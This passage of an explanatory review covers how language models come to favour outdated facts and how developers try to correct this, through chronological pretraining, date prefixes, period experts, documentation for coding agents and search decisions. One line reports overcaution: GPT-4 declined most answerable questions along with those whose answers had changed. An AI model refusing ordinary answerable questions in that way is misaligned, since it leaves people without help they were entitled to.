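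### The Kyutai experiment

Pilchen, Fabre and colleagues (2026), some of them at the French AI lab Kyutai, tested the effect of data order on much larger models in *Understanding Data Temporality Impact on Large Language Models Pre-training*. They trained models with 6 billion weights on 2.5 trillion tokens. One run used shuffled Common Crawl text, and the other went through the crawls in date order. They saved a version of the sequential model for each year and finished each version with a "cool-down" of 30,000 steps, gradually reducing the size of the weight adjustments to a tenth.

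For the test, they built a benchmark called KairosQA from Wikidata, a public database of facts. They chose popular subjects for which an answer had changed at least twice between 2018 and 2025, such as a footballer's team or the winner of an annual award. This gave them over 7,000 pairs of a subject and a relation, about 40% of which concern membership of sports teams. Each question names a year. In the multiple-choice version, the wrong options are answers that were right for the same subject in other years, and guessing succeeds about 25% of the time. In the other version, the model writes the answer itself.

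The shuffled model did best on questions about 2015 and 2020. Its scores fell steadily for later years and were close to chance for 2024. Each version of the sequential model did best on the year just before its training data ended. The final version scored highest on 2024 (38.6%) and lowest on 2020 (32.4%).

The two approaches produced similar results on general tests of language and knowledge. Partway through training, the sequential model was behind on MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, but it caught up by the end. Pilchen and colleagues suspect that uneven quality between crawls caused the lag. When they cooled down the 2021 model on 2024 text instead of 2021 text, its score on a set of general tests rose from 71.7% to 73.2%.

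The comparison is confounded because the shuffled run used crawls from 2020 to 2024 and the sequential run used crawls from 2018 to 2025. Only the final sequential model was trained on pages from 2025, which contain a lot about 2024. The sequential version that stopped in 2024 is a fairer comparison. It did best on 2023, a year by which the shuffled model's performance had already started to fall, so the extra year of data can't explain the whole pattern.

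The different year ranges could also have put the sequential model at a disadvantage. If each run divided its tokens evenly among its years, the shuffled model trained on about 0.5 trillion tokens from the 2024 crawls and the sequential model on only about 0.3 trillion. Training both models on the same years would show whether the ranges affected the results.

The researchers suggest that the shuffled model favored older facts because crawls repeat them, but they didn't count the repetitions. The model scored near chance, or 25%, on 2024 questions. A strong preference for older answers would have pushed its score below that, because those answers were wrong. The score fits better with the model having learned too little about 2024 to tell the options apart.

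KairosQA also doesn't test how a model answers questions that give no date. The researchers tried to test this with Zhao and colleagues' TAQA questions, but the F1 scores were only 1.5 to 10 out of 100 and barely differed between models. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the order of training data affects which years a model is most accurate about, but only indirect evidence about whether models prefer outdated answers.

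Ordering the data by date didn't remove the effect of frequency. When the final sequential model wrote its own answers about 2024, its F1 score was about 40 for the most popular tenth of subjects and only 10 to 15 for the less popular half.

### Trying to keep the older facts

The sequential model had partly forgotten older facts, so Pilchen and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to average the weights of the models from different years. The table shows multiple-choice accuracy for the final model alone, for an equal average, and for an average in which each model counted twice as much as the one before it.

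| Year in question | Final model | Equal average | Doubling average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 34.1% | 29.7% | 32.3% |
| 2020 | 32.4% | 26.9% | 31.7% |
| 2022 | 35.2% | 25.2% | 33.8% |
| 2024 | 38.6% | 24.6% | 33.5% |
| 2025 | 38.3% | 23.7% | 29.6% |

The doubling average weights finished models, instead of documents, with a half-life of one year. It did worse than the final model on every year, including the oldest, so averaging lost recent knowledge without recovering what the final model had forgotten.

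The second remedy, replay, mixed old text back in. Half of the final cool-down text came from a 2020 crawl, filtered for educational content. This slightly improved multiple-choice answers about older years but worsened answers about 2021–2025. Changing the proportion of old text only shifted the loss in accuracy from one period to the other.

*TiC-LM* (2025) reports better results from replay. Text from 114 Common Crawl snapshots was divided by month, and a model was updated on each month's text in turn. With a suitable learning-rate schedule and a fixed share of older text in each update, the model predicted unseen web text about as well as models retrained from scratch, using 2.6 times less computation.

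Differences in method partly explain why the two results seem to conflict. In *TiC-LM*, the model received old text throughout its updates, whereas Pilchen's team added one old year at the end. The measures also differed, and a model that predicts web pages well overall can still miss a player's latest change of football team.

*TiC-LM* found that replay was crucial for avoiding forgetting on general web text but mattered less on specific domains, including Wikipedia, Stack Exchange and code documentation. A coding model could therefore probably manage with less old text than a general one. The benchmark also includes a variant that gives exponentially less weight to older months, which is close to the half-life scheme. But its time-based tests mainly measure how well a model predicts text from each period, so they don't show whether such weighting would make a model switch to a new command.

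Training on text in chronological order could worsen the problem seen in law, where models applied China's Civil Code to cases that earlier statutes governed. Putting recent text late in training may be one of the causes, though nobody seems to have tested this. KairosQA questions name the year, but the final sequential model still did worse on earlier years, so stating the date doesn't fully undo the effect of order.

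### Labeling text with its date

Another approach leaves the balance of old and new text alone and tells the model when each document was written. Dhingra and colleagues tried this in 2021 with T5, a Google model that fills in blanks. They trained it further on a million news articles from each year from 2010 to 2018, with a prefix such as "year: 2014" before the text. They compared the resulting model with one trained on the same articles without dates and with a set of nine models, one for each year.

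The test used 50,310 fill-in-the-blank statements about facts that change, such as "Cristiano Ronaldo plays for ___", each tied to a year. The table gives F1 scores out of 100 for completing these statements and for filling in missing names and dates in news articles.

| Model | Facts, 2010–18 | Facts, 2019–20 | News, 2010–18 | News, 2019–20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No dates | 28.1 | 19.8 | 30.6 | 27.8 |
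| One model per year | 28.5 | 21.8 | 33.4 | 26.7 |
| Date prefixes | 29.6 | 22.2 | 32.1 | 29.5 |

The gains from prefixes are small but consistent. In one example, the model without dates named Janet Yellen as chair of the US Federal Reserve in 2019, and the model with prefixes correctly named Jerome Powell. None of the models could predict changes after 2018. The prefixes mostly helped with facts that were still true in 2019 and 2020.

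Prefixes helped larger models more. They raised the facts score of a model with 11 billion weights from 28.4 to 30.5, but made no real difference to the score of a model with 110 million. The benefit on news text was smaller when the training articles went back to 2004, presumably because the model had more years to distinguish.

Date prefixes also made models easier to update. Dhingra and colleagues continued training their models on a mix of articles from 2019 and earlier years. The model without dates improved on 2019 but got worse on 2010–2018, whatever the mix. The model with prefixes lost very little on the earlier years as long as new articles made up no more than 60% of the mix. With an even mix, 10,000 further steps worked as well as retraining for 300,000 steps.

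In principle, teaching a model to connect text with dates suits the problem best. In the example of the two commands, all the text from the last six months uses the new command, so such a model can give the current answer without forgetting the old answer. A developer can ask for the current answer by adding the current year to the prompt, and a lawyer can ask for the law as it stood in 2015.

But date prefixes require a date for every document, and many web pages don't have one. A publication date can also mislead, because an article from 2018 may describe events from 1990. Only about 4% of the sentences in the news articles named a year between 2010 and 2018, so for most of the rest the prefix was the only explicit clue to the year. All these models are very small by current standards, and it is unclear how much prefixes would help a large model that already infers dates from context.

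### Separate models for separate periods

Faro, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *TiMoE*, trained six small models, or "experts", each on two years of crawls between 2013 and 2024. For a question about year $t$, their system leaves out every expert whose period is later and combines the predictions of the rest:

$$P(x_{\text{next}} \mid x) = \sum_{k \le t} w_k(x)\,P_k(x_{\text{next}} \mid x)$$

Here $P_k$ is the prediction of the expert for period $k$, and the weights $w_k$ add up to 1. The weights can be equal, or a small network can compute them from the text of the question. To update the system, a developer trains a new expert and leaves the old ones unchanged, so training on new data doesn't overwrite what the old experts learned.

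On 10,063 multiple-choice questions about dated facts, the versions with learned weights beat ordinary models of about 3 billion parameters by around 3%, although each expert has only 480 million. But the ordinary models were at a disadvantage because they had to pick up the year from the prompt, whereas the new system received it as a separate input that automatically excluded experts trained on later data.

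Dividing the data lowered average accuracy on eight general tests to 49.6%, compared with 52.5% for a single model of the same design trained on all the text. Each expert was trained on only part of the corpus, and the one for 2023–2024 had 9.8 billion tokens, less than half as many as the one for 2017–2018. Answering a question about the present also requires running all six experts.

Leaving out later experts keeps later information out of an answer, but it doesn't prevent outdated answers to questions about the present, because the system uses every expert for those. In the example of the two commands, the training data for the five older experts would include only the old command. The newest expert would be trained on 1,500 pages about each command and would give the new one a probability of 50%. With equal weights, the combined probability of the new command would be about 8%, lower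 than the 13% from ordinary shuffled training. To avoid this, the learned weights would have to strongly favor the newest expert, or the developer would have to use that expert alone and lose the knowledge in the others.

Faro and colleagues also sorted pages by crawl date, so even the newest expert was trained on many old pages. They acknowledge that this can leave current knowledge underrepresented.

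### Keeping the newest copy

A more modest step is to keep only the latest version of each page when removing duplicates. This stops an old tutorial from entering the corpus once for every crawl it appears in. Suppose each of the 10,000 old pages in the example appeared in three crawls and each new page in one. The new command's share would be under 5%, and removing the extra copies would bring it back to 13%.

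That is still far from a majority, because most of the old pages are separate pages by other people that nobody has updated. No published study seems to have tested whether keeping the newest copy of a page makes a model's answers more current. *TiC-LM* tests the reverse, dropping the newer copy when an earlier month already contained the page. This suits a model that has already learned from the earlier copy, but it removes evidence that the page was still online later.

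### What developers disclose

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes two of these steps. Meta kept the most recent version of the page at each web address and added more recent web data in the later stages of pretraining to move the model's knowledge cutoff forward. Meta didn't publish a comparison with a model trained without these steps.

Results for the Llama 3.1 models suggest that the steps had a limited effect. Pęzik and colleagues found that the 70-billion-parameter version's recall of news dropped months before its stated cutoff, and the 8-billion version best predicts Wikipedia pages from 2019. The 8-billion version was also the only model in Pilchen's comparison to score above 10 on the undated TAQA questions, and it did so against the 2019 answers. Adding recent text late in training can evidently extend what a model knows without making it default to the more recent information.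 Adding more of it might have a larger effect but would also risk more forgetting.

Similarly, OLMo 2's use of tense was up to date after its second training stage, but most of its undated answers about changing facts were not.

There seems to be no public account of how much recent text developers added when training the leading models of late 2026, at what stage they added it, or whether they weighted documents by age. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether such methods help explain why newer models choose newer tools.

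### Choosing between the methods

| Method | Recent answers | Older knowledge | Cost | Dates needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-life weighting | Favored if the half-life is short | Fades with age | Little extra, but repeats recent text | When each page was written |
| Sequential pretraining | Best just before the cutoff | Partly forgotten | Similar to shuffled | Crawl dates |
| Updates with replay | Depends on the share of old text | Better preserved | Less than retraining | Crawl dates |
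| Date prefixes | Small gains in tests | Preserved | Little extra | Publication dates, and a date in the question |
| Experts by period | Good on dated questions | Preserved in old experts | Several models per answer, lower general scores | Crawl dates, and a date for the question |
| Keeping the newest copy | Probably a small gain | Loses earlier versions of pages | Little extra | Crawl dates |

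Sequential pretraining has the most direct evidence that it gives a fairly large model fresher knowledge, and it works with the crawl dates that developers already have. For a coding assistant that mainly writes new projects, some forgetting may be acceptable. For law, or for maintaining old software, date labels seem more suitable, because a model that defaults to the newest version will get many questions wrong.

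Thomas and colleagues found that loss rises steadily as the gap between years grows, which supports reducing the weight of documents gradually with age rather than setting a hard age limit. Their results don't establish what the half-life should be, and the best value is probably different for text about a software library than for text about medieval history.

Developers who want to find that value by experiment will need to score models separately on questions from each year. Benchmarks usually average scores across questions from many years, so a gain on recent questions can cancel out a loss on older ones. When Thomas and colleagues tested 19 open models on 12 dated benchmarks, the previous year's score predicted the next year's with about a third less error than the average of all earlier years did. Separate scores would show how much current knowledge a model gains from a given half-life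 and how much older knowledge it loses.

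## Correcting a model after pretraining

Developers can correct outdated answers after pretraining by changing the model's weights, either through fine-tuning or by editing single facts. They can also leave the weights alone and supply current information when someone uses the model, through search, documentation or instructions. Changing the weights can be enough when they already contain the current answer, as in Zhao and colleagues' fine-tuning towards a target year.

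### Changing the weights

Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts can destroy knowledge the model already had. Training small add-ons while leaving the original weights fixed can limit the damage. *Environment-Aware Code Generation* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach with Llama 3.1 8B. Each add-on, or "expert", specialized in certain library versions, and another component chose which experts to use for the libraries installed in a project. The researchers also tried giving the unmodified model retrieved documentation and code examples.

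They compared these approaches on tasks where a deprecated function still worked and its replacement was also available. Of these tasks, 82 involved writing new code and 82 involved migration, or adapting existing code to other library versions. The strict score counts only working answers that avoid deprecated functions, and the lenient score counts any working answer.

| Method | New code, strict | New code, lenient | Migration, strict | Migration, lenient |
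|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 21.95% | 30.49% | 42.68% | 64.63% |
| Retrieved documentation | 24.39% | 28.05% | 43.90% | 67.07% |
| Version experts | 26.83% | 31.71% | 50.00% | 80.49% |

The unmodified model used deprecated functions in seven of its 25 working answers for new code and 18 of its 53 for migration. The experts raised the strict score by only four tasks for new code and six for migration, and they increased the number of working migration answers that used deprecated functions from 18 to 25. The experts therefore helped the model write working code more than they helped it avoid deprecated functions. When Wu and colleagues tested combinations of library versions that the experts hadn't covered, the model did slightly worse with the experts than without them.

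Fact editing is a narrower change that adjusts the weights affecting one answer, such as the name of a company's chief executive, until the model gives the new name. Zhang and Choi (2023), in *Mitigating Temporal Misalignment by Discarding Outdated Facts*, pointed out that someone must first know which facts have changed. They also noted that researchers had tested editing only in artificial settings, and that it had not yet succeeded on benchmarks that test whether models have acquired new information.

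Side effects are still a problem. In Huang and colleagues' work on cancer staging, editing made the model's answers to clinicians' questions much worse.

An edit should also carry over to related facts. If an edited model names a new British prime minister, its answers about the prime minister's party and constituency should change too. Adjusting the weights to fit one statement doesn't guarantee this. When van Adrichem and colleagues edited the year a model gave as the current one, its use of tense barely changed. Those edits concerned the date rather than an ordinary fact, so they don't show how often a change of prime minister would carry over. Sometimes the model should also keep the old answer, such as when it is asked legal questions about earlier events.

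A model with an outdated preference has already learned the current answer, so a developer only has to make that answer more likely. Hossain and colleagues did this without changing the weights. They measured how adding a date to a question changed a model's activations, then added the average change to the activations for undated questions. This worked in 29–62% of the cases where a model had learned the later office-holder but preferred the earlier one. A random change of the same size worked in 18–31%, and putting a date in the prompt worked better than either.

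Finding those cases automatically is harder. The researchers trained a detector on the models' activations, but it scored only 0.47 to 0.66 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Without a good detector, a developer would have to apply the change to every question, including those the model already answers correctly.

### Supplying documentation

*When LLMs Lag Behind* tested what 11 models do when current documentation contradicts what they have learned. The researchers collected 270 changes to eight Python libraries, all from versions released after December 2023, and chose models with training cutoffs before that month. The libraries' maintainers had deprecated a function and recommended a replacement in 45 cases, modified a function in 128, and added a new one in 97.

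For each change, a model had to write a short program that demonstrated the updated function. It received a brief description of the change, either alone or with the function's documentation. Another model judged whether the program at least partly used the update, and the researchers then ran the programs that passed.

When the models had only the description, 74.64% of their programs used the update, and 42.55% of those ran. Documentation raised these figures to 92.87% and 66.36%. The share of all programs that both used the update and ran rose from 34% to 58%, and reached 67% when the researchers also prompted the models to reason first and then check their own code.

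Even with that best setup, 195 of 2,970 programs didn't use the update. In 82 of these, the model ignored the change. For example, GPT-4o mini was asked to demonstrate NumPy's new `unique_values` function but called the older `unique`. Another 56 used the old function, alone or with the new one. These two groups make up less than 5% of all programs.

A much larger group, 781 programs, used the update but failed to run. Wrong parameters caused about a quarter of these failures, and some of those parameters may have come from an older version of the function. Almost half the failures had nothing to do with the update. The study is therefore stronger evidence that these fairly weak models struggled to write correct code for unfamiliar functions than that they ignored documentation and relied on memory.

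The results resemble those in medicine, where models recognized most guideline revisions but left out parts of many. They are also consistent with LibEvoBench, where documentation improved accuracy but didn't eliminate errors.

### Documentation that is always in view

Vercel's *AGENTS.md outperforms skills in our agent evals*, from January 2026, compares ways of giving documentation to a coding agent. The tests used version 16 of Next.js, Vercel's framework for building websites. That version introduced functions missing from models' training data, so the tests concern out-of-date knowledge rather than a preference for outdated practices.

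In some setups, the agent had a "skill", a package of instructions and documents that it could open when it judged them relevant. In another, Vercel put an index of the documentation in the project's AGENTS.md file, which was part of every prompt.

| Setup | Tests passed |
|---|---|
| No documentation | 53% |
| Optional skill | 53% |
| Skill with an instruction to open it | 79% |
| Index always in view | 100% |

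The optional skill didn't help, and in 56% of cases the agent never opened it. With an explicit instruction, the agent opened it more than 95% of the time, but its results depended on the wording. In one test, the agent wrote the right page but missed a required change to a settings file when told to open the skill first, and got both right when told to explore the project first.

The index is only 8 kilobytes, because it lists where to find each document instead of including the full text. The agent still has to open the documents, but it doesn't have to think of looking for them. Part of the gain may have come from an instruction in the index to rely on the documents over what the model had learned in training. Vercel doesn't name the model or give the number of tests. The percentages are consistent with 19 tests, in which case the agent passed four more with the index than with the best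 skill setup.

The developers of Next.js have since built this approach into the framework. Next.js (2026) announced in March that new projects would include an AGENTS.md file giving agents access to documentation for the installed version. According to Next.js's guide for coding agents, this documentation now comes with the framework's installation files, so updating the framework also updates the documentation. From version 16.3, the framework also adds instructions to existing projects when it detects a coding agent, warning that the installed version may differ from the model's training data. Because the documentation matches the installed version, it can also prevent a model from using functions that are too new for the project.

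The newest agents may no longer need this help. Five agents, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, scored 100% without the AGENTS.md file on Next.js's results page, which counts a test as passed if any of four attempts succeeds. Their training data may have covered Next.js 16, or they may have found what they needed in the installed files.

Older agents often gained a lot from documentation. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for instance, went from 43% to 75%. The scores of older agents may be too low, however, because any test added since an agent was last run counts as a failure. Eight older agents scored exactly 75% with documentation, possibly because missing tests capped their scores.

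### Deciding when to look something up

A model with a search tool may not use it to check an outdated answer, because the model can be confident in that answer. In the earlier example, the model gives the old command a probability of 87%, so a system that searches only when the model is unsure would accept the old command.

Zhang and Choi proposed fact-duration prediction, which estimates how long a fact is likely to remain true. A chief executive may stay for several years, while the location of the most recent Summer Olympics normally changes every four. They trained a small language model on the start and end dates of facts from Wikidata and used its estimates to adjust a question-answering system's confidence:

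$$c_m = c\sum_{d \ge m} P(d)$$

Here $c$ is the system's original confidence in an answer, $m$ is the time since its training data was collected, and $P(d)$ is the probability that a fact of this kind lasts for a time $d$. If the system is 90% confident but the fact has a 60% chance of lasting three years, its confidence after three years falls to 54%.

The test used 322 questions about 2021 on systems trained on answers from 2018. The answers to 157 of the questions had changed. For a system that answered from memory, the adjustment cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.265 to 0.131.

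The researchers also used the estimates to decide when to search. The system answered 17.4% of questions correctly from memory, and a second system that always searched an updated copy of Wikipedia answered 19.6% correctly. A combined system, which searched only when the estimated chance that the fact had changed was at least 50%, answered 20.5% correctly and searched on 45.7% of questions. It got only three more answers right than the system that always searched, so the clearer benefit is that it needed less than half as many searches.

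At the time, GPT-4 declined to answer 95% of the questions whose answers had changed, but also 79% of those whose answers had not.

Fact-duration prediction deals mainly with staleness, because it counts time from the date of the training data. If a model's effective cutoff is several years earlier than that date, the model may already be out of date when the count starts. A developer could count from the effective cutoff instead, but that cutoff varies by subject and is harder to measure.

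In *Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?*, Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025) later used a simpler distinction between evergreen questions, whose answers stay the same, and mutable ones. They built a multilingual set of questions with these labels, trained a small classifier to tell the two kinds apart, and used it to help explain when GPT-4o looks things up.

Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026), in *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, tested when commercial models search. They wrote 200 multiple-choice questions about news from November 2025, which they believed was after the models' training cutoffs, and 200 about general knowledge. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched on 90–92% of the news questions and only 1% of the general-knowledge questions.

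Wording strongly influenced whether the models searched. The two models searched 98–99% of the time when a news question contained a year or a word such as "recent", and 77–82% of the time when it didn't. Mistral Small searched on only 20% of the news questions. On many of the rest, it chose "not enough information" without searching.

The study is preliminary, with one run per question and some differences between the models' prompts. The need to search may also be more obvious for its questions than for questions about facts that have changed. Unlike the name of a chief executive, the price of gold on a particular day in November 2025 has no well-known older answer.

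Models also differ greatly in how readily they search. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee et al., 2026) tested four models on the same 1,000 prompts from real users. GPT-5.3-chat searched on 14% of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 83%. Instructions explain part of such differences. Given the search instructions published for GPT-5.3-chat, o4-mini searched on 48% of the prompts, down from 63%. That was still more than three times GPT-5.3-chat's rate, so the models themselves also differ.

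Searching didn't reliably make answers more accurate. Amani and colleagues reran the prompts on which each model had searched, this time with search turned off. On a five-point scale of factual accuracy, GPT-5.3-chat scored 3.50 with search and 2.81 without it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored slightly lower with search, at 3.29 compared with 3.41 without it.

### Using what a search finds

A model can give an outdated answer even when its search finds the current one. *Retrieved but Not Read* (Walters, Chen and Toni, 2026) tested this with 225 facts that changed after February 2026. In one case, GPT-5.6 Luna checked whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal, five months after Enrique Lores had taken over the job. It ran one search, opened none of the 18 results and wrongly confirmed that Chriss was, citing an old article on PayPal's website.

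When Luna searched, it answered from the short previews in the search results, without opening a page, 53.6% of the time. The researchers then gave Luna and six open-model setups the same saved search results. Across all of them, 6.4% of answers were outdated when the model opened no page, compared with 1.3% when it opened a page and cited it. Differences between the models explain part of this gap, because the smallest, Qwen3-8B, opened pages least often and was also the least accurate.

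A more controlled test used about 50 sports claims. Gemma 4 31B accepted 14 outdated claims out of 50 when it had to find the right page itself, but none when the researchers put that page in the prompt. Qwen3-8B improved less, from 16 of 49 to 8 of 49.

To see why some errors remained, Walters and colleagues tracked how strongly each layer of three models favored a footballer's old and new clubs. When Qwen3-8B gave the wrong answer, the new club at first led in the upper layers, but the old one overtook it in the final layers. The same happened in GPT-OSS-20B, while in Gemma the old club led throughout. But the prompts also named the old club, so the models may have taken the old answer from there rather than from their training.

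Models might make better use of search results if they learned to do so earlier. Developers usually teach search in post-training, but Ponkshe, Je and colleagues (2026), in *Search From the Start*, taught it during pretraining. They inserted search queries and retrieved text into ordinary documents and trained models with the usual loss, leaving out the retrieved tokens $R$:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t \notin R}\log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

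The model therefore learns to write queries and to use the results to predict what comes next in the document, but not to reproduce the results. A model with 1.4 billion weights trained this way matched or beat an ordinary model with 3.3 billion on questions that require a lot of factual knowledge. The advantage persisted after both types of model received further training on search examples.

Ponkshe and colleagues forced every model to begin with a query, so these tests don't show whether such a model would search when it needed to. They found that the models trained to search from the start more often followed supplied text that contradicted established facts. That helps when the retrieved page is newer than the model's training data, but it could do harm when the page is out of date, like the PayPal article.
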